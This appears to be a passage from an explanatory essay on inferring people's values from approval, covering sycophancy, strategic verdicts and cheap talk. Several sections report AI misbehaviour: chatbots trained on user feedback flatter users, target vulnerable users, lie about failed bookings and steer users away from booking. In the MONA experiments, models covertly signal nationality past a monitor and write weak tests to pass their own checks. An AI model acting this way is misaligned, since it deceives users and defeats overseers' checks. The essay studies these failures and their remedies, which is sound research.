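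Christiano considered it an open question whether anyone could build an intelligent agent without goal-directed behaviour developing inside it. He was more worried about designers searching through many possible agents and keeping the ones that behave best in tests. They would have little control over how such an agent worked inside, and it might not earn approval outside the tests. Training a neural network on thumbs-up data is closer to this search than to Christiano's design. Its failures are therefore only weak evidence against approval-direction as he defined it, though they are strong evidence about the methods companies have actually tried.

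### How flattery spoils the evidence

Suppose again that Vera expected the fast road and the car takes the slow one, which is worth 2 more to her if she wants safety and 1 less if she wants speed. As it turns onto the slow road, the car now says, "You obviously care about those children." The compliment doesn't affect the trip and is worth nothing to Vera, but it makes her more inclined to praise the car. Let the compliment add 3 inside the brackets of σ in the logistic formula, with β = 1.

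| What Vera wants | Chance of approval without the compliment | Chance of approval with it | Value of the slow road, compared with the fast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.88 | 0.99 | +2, with or without the compliment |
| Speed | 0.27 | 0.88 | −1, with or without the compliment |

If Vera is in a hurry, she now approves of a drive more than three times as often as before, though she likes it no better. If the learner ignores the effect of the compliment, it will assign a 97% probability to her wanting safety after three approvals in a row. A hurried Vera gives three approvals in a row 68% of the time with the compliment, compared with only 2% without it.

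A learner that knows about the effect avoids this mistake but can't recover the lost information. Starting from even odds, one approval raises the probability of "safety" to only 53%, compared with 77% if the car had kept quiet. A learner that guessed what Vera wants from a single verdict would be right 81% of the time without the compliment and 56% with it. As the flattery gets stronger, both chances of approval approach 1, until the learner can infer nothing from her approval.

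A car that uses verdicts only as evidence therefore has a reason not to flatter Vera, because flattery ruins its data. A car that maximises approval has an incentive to flatter her. The compliment makes sense only on the slow road, where it gets a hurried Vera's approval 88% of the time, compared with 50% for the fast road she expected. The approval-maximising car will therefore take the slow road every day, although each trip leaves her worse off by 1.

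The learner could measure the effect of the compliment by leaving it out on randomly chosen drives. If Vera, when in a hurry, approved of 27% of drives without the compliment and 88% of drives with it, the logistic formula would recover the 3 that the compliment adds. But this works only for kinds of influence that somebody has thought to leave out.

Some influence makes a verdict better evidence. If the car truthfully tells Vera that the fast road passes a school, she may change her verdict because she now understands the drive, as the fourth premise requires. The right response is less clear if the car talks her into enjoying slow drives. Her approval then accurately reflects what she wants now, but it doesn't show that the car gave her what she wanted when she got in.

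### Training on hearts and thumbs

Han and colleagues ran a test with real users of Meta's chatbot, who can leave hearts on its messages. They trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the training gave to the predicted chance of a heart, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
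|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (comparison version) | (comparison version) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The versions trained for hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye, and said it again each time the user typed more. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages, but the training changed the chatbot's manner for everyone.

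Hearts had looked like a sensible choice because, before the training, the researchers had found that new users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this kind of correlation can disappear once a chatbot learns to get hearts by saying goodbye. The drop in helpfulness also needs some caution, because the score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' comparisons. The drop means that training for one group's approval lowered the predicted approval of another group.

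OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It doesn't estimate how much these ratings contributed. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

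Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trials measured success partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If training has taught a model to win thumbs-up by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in such a trial. To catch the problem, a company needs evidence that the model has not already learned to influence.

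People disagree about whether to use this feedback in training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called including thumbs-up data "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both can be right, because a signal that helps identify bad answers can still be harmful to maximise.

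Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, reached a similar conclusion at Meta. They developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward model used comparisons made by paid annotators. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up, and in a small study these largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found the predictions unsuitable to optimise directly with reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

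| What they observed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Users often ignore an early clarifying question and react to the final answer | The predictions favour long answers over asking what the user meant |
| Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation | The predictions favour flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" |
| The ratio of positive to negative reactions depends on the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play | The model can predict the reaction from the kind of conversation, without assessing the answer |
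| The user's mood earlier in the conversation helps to predict the reaction | The model gives too much weight to that mood and too little to the latest answer |

The first two problems are forms of selective expression. They distort any estimate of what users want, but they do more damage when a chatbot can exploit them. Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up predictions as an extra score for choosing which sample answers to train on, which limits how much the training can exploit errors in the predictions.

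Paid annotators' judgements did not entirely solve the problem. The reward model for user conversations preferred the twelfth version's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. When real users tried the new version for a week, a measure of how deeply they engaged with it fell by 2.9%. The researchers now treat a preference above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to exploit errors in the reward model. But their final measure was engagement, and people can spend a long time on conversations they later regret.

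### Targeting the people who respond

A chatbot that talks to many people can also learn whom to flatter. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly ran a round of conversations and then trained the chatbot with KTO.

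They built four settings where they expected trouble. In one, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot had started almost entirely harmless, but it learned to encourage these users within a few rounds.

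Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who would. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to identify them from background information about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the researchers did not tell the chatbot that these users were gullible.

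Average approval can hide this behaviour. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users like good advice and approve of it 80% of the time, while the other 20 approve of it only 10% of the time. An honest chatbot gets 786 approvals. One that gives the 20 what they want, and gets their approval 90% of the time, gets 802. The company would see its approval rate rise from 78.6% to 80.2%, and might conclude that the chatbot had improved. Standard tests did not reveal the problem in the experiment either, since with 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

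Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but made the chatbot look safer on tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

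The users were simulated, so the study can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The researchers also chose settings where approval and welfare were likely to conflict, and they admit that one of the four, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. The study does show that a fairly simple training method can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits a small group of users, without anyone intending it. These users' approval is especially misleading evidence for a learner trying to infer utility, because they approve most often where the chatbot harms them most.

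### How far AI can move people's judgement

Flattery only has to change what people say, but AI can also change what they think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral conversation on another topic, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

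The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. An AI limited to messages of human length, written at human speed, did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of false claims.

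Five to ten months later, the shift that AI had produced had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Chatbots usually collect a thumbs-up within seconds of an answer, when any persuasive effect is probably strongest. A learner that asked again months later would get verdicts less influenced by the chatbot, though people may also have forgotten what they were judging.

Hidden persuasion had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their view of a universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation, given to some of the other participants,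 moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The second study suggests that it would be hard for a chatbot to change what people want without their noticing, at least in two months and on a subject that seldom comes up. This is less reassuring about thumbs-up data, because both studies measured political opinions and used systems that were instructed to persuade. A chatbot that learns from approval only has to make people a little more likely to give it a thumbs-up, which doesn't require changing anyone's opinion of a basic income, and it can learn how to do this from millions of people.

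### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove part of the incentive. They expect the problem to grow as AI systems become more capable, and cite a 2019 warning by Christiano that such systems may learn to look good in evaluations without being good. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system can profit from an action now that makes later rewards easier to get. MONA trains each action only on

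r₁ + A₁,

where r₁ is the immediate reward and A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Like TAMER, MONA ignores later signals, but it adds the condition that approval must not depend on the outcome.

Suppose the car gives Vera a compliment that sounds odd today and lowers her chance of approving by 0.1, but makes her like the car more and raises that chance by 0.2 on each of the next five drives. If later rewards count in full, the compliment yields a net gain of 0.9 under ordinary reinforcement learning, so the car learns to give it. MONA counts only the immediate loss of 0.1, so the car doesn't learn to give the compliment.

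Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a language model that first rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

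In a programming task, the model wrote its own tests and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, which the researchers confirmed with separate tests.

A program trained with MONA misses strategies that are good for reasons its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. This is also the first objection to approval-directed agents, and Farquhar and colleagues accept the limitation. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but think designers may need it for systems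 whose plans people can no longer check.

MONA also doesn't prevent the simplest kind of flattery. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. The compliment that raises Vera's approval from 27% to 88% when she is hurried works within a single drive, so the car would still learn to use it.

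This approach conflicts with the remedy for hidden failures, which is to let people check the result before they judge it. Liang and colleagues propose a similar remedy for sycophancy, in which evaluators see a simulation of what an answer would lead to. But when Farquhar and colleagues made MONA's approval depend on a simulated outcome, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the model went back to covertly conveying nationality through its tone.

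A designer can use both kinds of verdict by keeping them separate. The designer could train the car on Vera's opinion of each route before the drive, and have the learner estimate her utility from her verdicts on a random sample of drives that she inspected fully afterwards. The car would then have no incentive to distort those later verdicts. But if the designer then trained the car to maximise the utility estimated from that sample, the car would again gain by influencing what she saw and said after each drive.

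## Approval given for its effect

Vera can say "good" to get something from the car, Otto, or anyone else listening, just as the car can flatter her to get a "good". *Strategic expression* means choosing a verdict for its effect. The argument's sixth premise requires verdicts to be sincere. A strategic verdict can still be sincere, and it violates the premise only if it is a *misreport*, a verdict that differs from what the evaluator thinks of the act. Vera might have any of four aims.

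| Vera's aim | Example | Is her verdict a misreport? |
|---|---|---|
| To teach | She praises the detour so that Otto will take it again | Only if she exaggerates, perhaps to encourage a nervous beginner |
| To change attitudes | She praises the detour so that other passengers will come to like it | Usually not, since she likes it herself |
| To look good | She condemns a speeding driver because her friends are listening | Sometimes |
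| To avoid trouble | Her boss's driving frightens her, and she says it was fine | Yes |

Even when Vera is sincere, her aim affects when she speaks and how strongly. A learner that ignores her aim can draw wrong conclusions from honest verdicts.

### Verdicts meant to teach

An *assistance game* is a model of a person and a machine that share the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function that determines it. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The payoff can be how well the machine serves the person or how accurately it infers what the person wants. Either way, the person gains by being informative and has no reason to mislead the machine.

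Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what a learner should assume about such a person. A *literal* human acts on what she prefers, while a *pedagogic* human picks the action that best teaches a learner who takes her literally. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A literal person who doesn't mind the grass uses both equally often, but a pedagogic one always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

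Verdicts can work the same way. Suppose a literal Vera says "good" after half the drives she likes and never after the others, while a pedagogic Vera praises every drive she likes because she knows the learner is listening. Otto takes the river road, and she says nothing. A *literal learner*, which assumes she is literal, lowers its estimate of the chance that she liked the drive from 50% to 33%. A *pedagogic learner*, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to zero.

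Either learner can be wrong about Vera. If she is teaching, the literal learner's estimate of 33% is too high, though it falls to 11% after three silent trips. If she is literal, the pedagogic learner is certain that she dislikes a road she may love.

Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic learner's mistake is never the less costly of the two. Let U(human, learner) be the shared payoff.

1. The pedagogic learner is the best partner for a pedagogic human, so U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal).
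2. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal human does, so U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal).
3. The literal learner is the best partner for a literal human, so U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

Together, these steps imply that a literal learner with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a literal human. The proof applies to verdicts as well as demonstrations, but the second step assumes that people who try to teach succeed at least a little. The dog-training experiments give some reason to doubt this, because people training reward-maximising programs kept giving praise that taught the programs to walk in circles.

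Milli and Dragan also compared the two learners on data Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles had three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others could also earn whatever a second person scored after watching them.

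As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with literal people than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better even with the people who were teaching, though not significantly so in statistical terms. One reason may be that only 70% of those people fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pedagogic learner was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

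Milli and Dragan prove that a model of people can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. Here is their example with verdicts as the behaviour. Three passengers want safety, and two of them say "good" and one says "fine". Six want speed, and two of them say "fine" and four say "bad". Model A has all these frequencies right. Model B wrongly assumes that people who want speed say "fine" two-thirds of the time. A learner that starts from even odds and is given the verdict "fine" puts the chance that the passenger wants speed at 1/2 with model A and 2/3 with model B. Two of the three passengers who said "fine" did want speed, so model B gives the better inference.

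Model B does better here only because its error cancels another one. The learner started from even odds, although twice as many passengers wanted speed as safety. With the right starting odds, model A would also give 2/3. A designer who improves the observation model should therefore check the starting odds too.

### Verdicts meant to change attitudes

Vera may also want to change what people like. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished between using words *descriptively*, to communicate beliefs, and *dynamically*, to vent feelings or to move others to act or feel differently. He argued that the main use of moral judgements is "to create an influence". When you tell a man he shouldn't steal, you want him to disapprove of stealing, and you will feel you have failed if he only learns that you disapprove.

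Stevenson considered translating "this is good" as "I do like this; do so as well", but found it inaccurate because nobody can start liking something by trying. "Good" works by suggestion and directs the listener's attention to the thing itself.

Stevenson gives the example of a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If he only wanted people to know that he approved of war, he would not need to insist, because they would readily believe him. He insists because he wants them to approve of it too, and he might insist even more if he found that few people did.

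The munitions maker is sincere, but a learner could still misjudge how much he likes war from how strongly he praises it, because the strength of his praise also depends on how many people disagree with him. Similarly, Vera might praise the detour once among passengers who already like it and ten times among passengers who don't, although her utility for it is the same on both trips.

A learner can also attribute a speaker's wish to the wrong people. Stevenson describes a mother who tells her children, "One thing is certain, we all like to be neat." If she believed this, she wouldn't bother to say it. Her remark is good evidence that she wants the children to be neat, but poor evidence that they want to be neat.

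If the influence works, it also changes later verdicts. Stevenson thought that people in one community have similar attitudes largely because each person who calls something "good" influences the next, who passes the influence on. Passengers whom Vera has won over really do like the slow road now, but their approval is not independent evidence of what they would have wanted without her.

Stevenson offers a philosophical analysis, with no experiment to support it. He accepts that moral judgements always contain some description, and that "good" expresses the speaker's own favourable attitude, so whether Vera's verdict is favourable or unfavourable is still evidence of her utility. He would use her tone of voice and the circumstances to judge whether she is using words dynamically, but tone is missing when she gives a thumbs-up on a screen.

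### Verdicts meant for an audience

People also judge Vera by what she says about Otto, so she can gain or lose by saying it. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that people sometimes punish selfishness to show that they are not selfish themselves. Punishing someone takes time and risks retaliation. If this is usually less of a burden for trustworthy people, perhaps because others reward or protect them, then willingness to punish is evidence of trustworthiness.

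For example, suppose half of the people you meet are trustworthy. A trustworthy partner is worth 1 to you and an exploitative one is worth -2, so you would lose 0.5 on average by picking a partner at random. Suppose also that 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people can punish at little loss to themselves, and that only those people punish. Then 80% of punishers are trustworthy, and you gain 0.4 on average by choosing one. Only 40% of non-punishers are trustworthy, and you lose 0.8 on average by choosing one. You therefore have reason to prefer punishers, which gives people a reason to punish even if they don't much care about the act they are punishing.

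Jordan and colleagues tested the theory in an online game. In the first stage, some participants could pay to punish a person who had refused to share money with a stranger. In the second, another participant saw what one of them had done and chose how much money to send that person. The amount tripled, and the recipient decided how much to return. In one version, the first-stage participants could only punish, while in another they could also share money with a stranger.

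| | Could only punish | Could punish or help |
|---|---|---|
| Share who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra money sent to punishers, in percentage points | 16 | 4 |
| Extra money returned by punishers, in percentage points | 8 | −0.3 (not significant) |

When people could only punish, punishers were more trusted and more trustworthy than non-punishers. When people could also help, helping was a much stronger signal, and punishing was a weak sign of a person's character. Helpers received 37 percentage points more than non-helpers and returned 22 points more.

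The participants presumably disliked selfishness just as much in both versions, but about a quarter fewer punished it when they had another way to look good. A learner that measured their dislike by how often they punished would get a different estimate from each version.

An audience can also lead people to condemn an act when they doubt that they should. *Punitive but Discerning* (Jordan and Kteily, 2024) reports eight studies with 15,472 Americans. Participants were more likely to punish politically charged wrongs when members of their own party could see them do it, even among those who questioned whether the punishment was moral.

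However, the audience did not make people less discerning. It increased punishment at least as much in clear cases as in ambiguous ones, so they still punished the clearer wrongs more. For a learner, such an audience works much like a stricter evaluator. It can mislead the learner about how bad each act seems to Vera, but it is less likely to change how she ranks them.

A designer may be able to use people's concern for reputation to get better verdicts. In *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking* (2023), Jordan and Kteily found that observers preferred people who had considered an opposing perspective before punishing. More people considered one when observers could see whether they had. If Vera's friends could see whether she had watched the recording before condemning Otto, she might be more likely to watch it.

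Sometimes Vera only wants to stay out of trouble. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the economist Timur Kuran, who calls what a person would express without social pressure their *private preference*, and what they convey to others their *public preference*. *Preference falsification* means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. If Vera tells her boss that his driving was fine, her public preference is for more of it, but her private preference is for a taxi. If every employee does the same, a learner will find unanimous approval of driving that none of them likes.

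Pollsters can detect this with a *list experiment*. They ask half of the employees how many of three harmless statements they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same three statements plus "The boss drives badly." If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, about 60% of employees agree with the extra statement, and hardly any individual answer reveals whether that person does. The method measures the opinion of a group, so the learner can't use it to find out what Vera thinks. But the learner can use it to recognize that her praise is weak evidence and to set a better starting probability.

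### When the evaluator and the listener want different things

An evaluator who exaggerates has to consider how the listener will interpret her. Suppose Vera owns a bakery on the slow road. She has an honest opinion of how often Otto should take that road, but would like him to take it a little more often. Economists call her verdict *cheap talk* because she loses nothing by giving it and Otto can't check it.

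Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a sender in this position divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. With only approval and disapproval available, there are two intervals, and we can work out where the boundary lies.

Let m be the merit of the slow road, meaning the share of trips on which Vera honestly thinks Otto should take it. Otto regards every value of m from 0 to 1 as equally likely. He hears her verdict and then takes the road on a share a of his trips. His loss is (a − m)², and hers is (a − m − b)², where b is how much more often she wants him to take the road than its merit warrants. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same two loss functions.

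1. Suppose Vera approves whenever m is above some cutoff t. After approval, Otto knows that m is between t and 1, so his best choice is the midpoint, (1 + t)/2. After disapproval, it is t/2.
2. When m is exactly t, both verdicts must suit Vera equally well, or she would move the cutoff. She would then like Otto to choose t + b, so this must lie halfway between his two choices: t + b = 1/4 + t/2.
3. Solving for t gives **t = 1/2 − 2b**.

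The cutoff is above zero only if b is less than 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, Vera approves of everything and Otto learns nothing.

| b | Vera approves when merit is above | Otto's estimate after approval | Otto's estimate after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.50 | (she never disapproves) |

Suppose b is 0.1 and Otto at first expects Vera to approve only when merit is above 0.5. She gains by approving whenever it is above 0.4. Each time he adjusts his expectation to match her cutoff, she gains by lowering it again, to 0.35, then to 0.325, and so on towards 0.3, where neither has a reason to change.

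Otto's estimates are still right on average, but Vera's verdicts give him less information, which leaves them both worse off. His average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.021 if Vera kept to a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.083 if she gave no verdict. Vera's average loss is always higher than his by b², or 0.01, so she would also benefit from committing to the honest cutoff, but she can't do so while Otto has no way to check that she is keeping to it.

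A finer scale may not help. With these loss functions, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three distinct grades are therefore possible only if b is below 1/12, and five only if it is below 1/40. With b at 0.1, Otto would learn no more from a five-star scale than from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The conflict arises because Otto wants to match the road's merit rather than Vera's wishes. A learner that served only Vera and knew about the bakery could add b to its estimate of m. Then, as in an assistance game, she would have no reason to exaggerate. But a learner that also serves other people can't simply give her what she wants, and when many people's verdicts shape one system, each person may have a further reason to exaggerate.

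Real people often dislike lying, which makes their verdicts more informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders of this kind. We can model this dislike in Vera's case by supposing that she loses k if she approves of the slow road when its merit is below 0.5. The cutoff then becomes 1/2 − 2b + 2k, up to a maximum of 1/2. With b at 0.1, a k of 0.05 raises the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.4, and a k of 0.1 makes her completely honest.

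Experiments suggest that people are more honest than the basic theory predicts. In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2010), Wang, Spezio and Camerer gave senders an incentive to exaggerate and found that the senders' messages still contained more information about the truth than the equilibrium predicts. A learner that assumed purely selfish exaggeration would therefore discount people's verdicts too much.

### When some evaluators approve of everything

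A learner may know that some evaluators are insincere without knowing which ones. Suppose honest evaluators approve of 90% of good acts and 20% of bad ones. Approval from an honest evaluator is then 4.5 times as likely after a good act as after a bad one (0.9/0.2). Now suppose 30% of evaluators approve of everything, perhaps to avoid trouble.

| | After a good act | After a bad act | Ratio, good to bad |
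|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Disapproval | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 1 to 8 |

If the odds start even, one approval now raises the chance that the act was good to 68%, compared with 82% if everyone were honest. A disapproval lowers it to 11% in both cases, because only honest evaluators disapprove and the rest approve of everything.

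If 30% of evaluators instead condemned everything to look strict, approval would keep its full weight, but disapproval would be only 2.3 times as likely after a bad act as after a good one, down from 8 times. The learner should therefore discount only the verdict that people have a motive to fake.

The learner can also use a person's record to tell whether they approve of everything. One sincere disapproval proves that Vera does not, so her approvals count at the full ratio of 4.5 from then on. If she instead approves of ten drives in a row, from a set in which half the drives are good, the learner should be 99% sure that she approves of everything, and ignore her praise. An honest evaluator approves of 55% of such drives and would approve of ten in a row only about once in 400 times.

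This calculation assumes that people are either always honest or never honest. If Vera criticises strangers freely but always praises her boss, her criticism of strangers doesn't make her praise for the boss any more credible.

### Inferring the motive along with the judgement

A learner often has to infer both whether an act was bad and why the evaluator condemned it from a single verdict. Suppose the learner assigns a 50% probability to Otto having driven badly and, independently, a 50% probability to Vera having a grudge against him. If she has no grudge, she criticises 90% of his bad drives and 10% of his good ones. If she has a grudge, she criticises 80% of his drives, whether good or bad.

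After one criticism, the chance the drive was bad rises to 65%, and the chance of a grudge to 62%. If the learner knew the critic had no grudge, it would be 90% sure the drive was bad. If a camera showed the drive was good, it would be 89% sure of the grudge. If she were Otto's friend, with only a 10% chance of a grudge, her criticism would raise the chance the drive was bad to 84%.

People reason in roughly this way, according to Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*. They model how an observer interprets an authority's choice of punishment. The observer assumes that the authority weighs three things, which in simplified form give each possible punishment p the utility

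U(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α_justice × U_justice(p) + α_self × U_self(p).

U_target is the harm to the person punished, U_self is what the authority gains or loses, and U_justice is highest when the punishment is proportional to the wrong. The α's represent the authority's motives, which are bias for or against the target, concern for justice, and selfishness. The observer assumes that the authority chooses p with probability proportional to exp(βU(p)), much as in the formula for Vera's approval. The observer then uses Bayesian updating to infer the authority's likely motives and the wrongness of the act together.

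Radkani and colleagues tested the model with invented societies and invented acts such as "daxing", so that participants had no prior opinions about them. In the first study, 358 people read about an authority who punished such an act harshly, mildly or not at all. When they believed that the authority cared about justice, punishment raised their rating of the act's wrongness by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no punishment. When they believed that the authority cared little about justice, punishment raised the rating by only about 0.7 points. When they already believed that the act was harmless, the increase was only about 0.3 points, and they thought less of an authority who punished it.

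A second study, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the person who had acted. Participants learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor left it unpunished, because neither had a motive to do so. In a third study, with 361 people, participants judged authorities who acted against their own interests to be less selfish and more concerned with justice. The model, with parameters fitted only to the first study, predicted most of these results well but was least accurate about selfishness.

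Incentives also matter when the observer is the person being punished. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties received money for punishing, the people they punished went on to contribute less to others. They argue that the money makes it harder to infer the punisher's motives and the group's norms from the punishment. A designer who pays evaluators for every fault they find may make their criticism harder to interpret in the same way.

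Observers with different starting beliefs may still disagree after seeing the same punishments, even if they update correctly. In a fourth study, participants watched an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. Some began by believing that daxing was wrong, and others that it was harmless. After four punishments, the two groups were still 2 points apart on how wrong it was. They were also 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice, though both had started out uncertain about this. A third group, which began uncertain about daxing but sure that the authority was fair, ended up with almost the same beliefs as the group that had thought daxing was wrong from the start.

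Two learners who hear Vera criticise Otto's driving every day could disagree in the same way. One would conclude that he drives badly, and the other that she dislikes him. To settle the question, they need her verdicts on drives whose quality they already know, or on similar drives by somebody else.

These studies used short written stories and English-speaking adults in the United States. They show how people interpret punishment, not whether those interpretations are correct. The formula is still a useful observation model for a learner, because the α's describe part of the evaluator's own utility, but it has to allow for a punisher who anticipates the inference. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, by Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, describes authorities who choose a punishment partly for what observers will conclude about their motives. Similarly, if Vera knows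 that praise from a rival is more convincing, she may pretend to be Otto's rival.

### Lies as evidence about values

Insincere verdicts could be useful evidence if people show visible signs when they lie about what they want. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong explains how people can sometimes see from a grimace or a hesitation that someone is lying about their values, even though he and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences.

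1. People have an internal model of their own values, and they use a similar model to interpret other people.
2. Their own values therefore feel like facts to them.
3. Lying about values then produces the same signs as lying about facts.
4. So a designer could train an AI system to detect lies about facts, where the truth is known, and then apply it to statements about values.

The third step is an assumption, as Armstrong acknowledges. If it holds, a reliable detector could tell a sincere Vera from the reversed one who praises what she dislikes, which verdicts alone can't do. The detector could do this because the reversed Vera would be lying when she said she wanted the children to be safe.

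Research on factual lies gives the proposal partial support. Wang, Spezio and Camerer recorded where senders looked and how their pupils changed while they decided what to report. The senders' messages and gaze together predicted the truth about twice as often as the equilibrium theory would. With these measurements, receivers could have earned 16 to 21% more. But the senders were hiding a fact about the game, so the experiment is evidence that exaggeration produces measurable signs, but it doesn't show whether lies about values produce the same ones.

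Sincere mistakes are a more serious difficulty. A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that most people who claim values they plainly lack aren't lying. They believe they are kind or love animals, and don't notice when they act otherwise. A detector would classify their statements as honest, and a learner that treated honest statements as accurate would infer values those people don't act on. Armstrong defines a person's values by their model of themselves, so one could argue that the sincere belief is what matters. The learner would then be estimating what people think guides their choices rather than what actually guides them.

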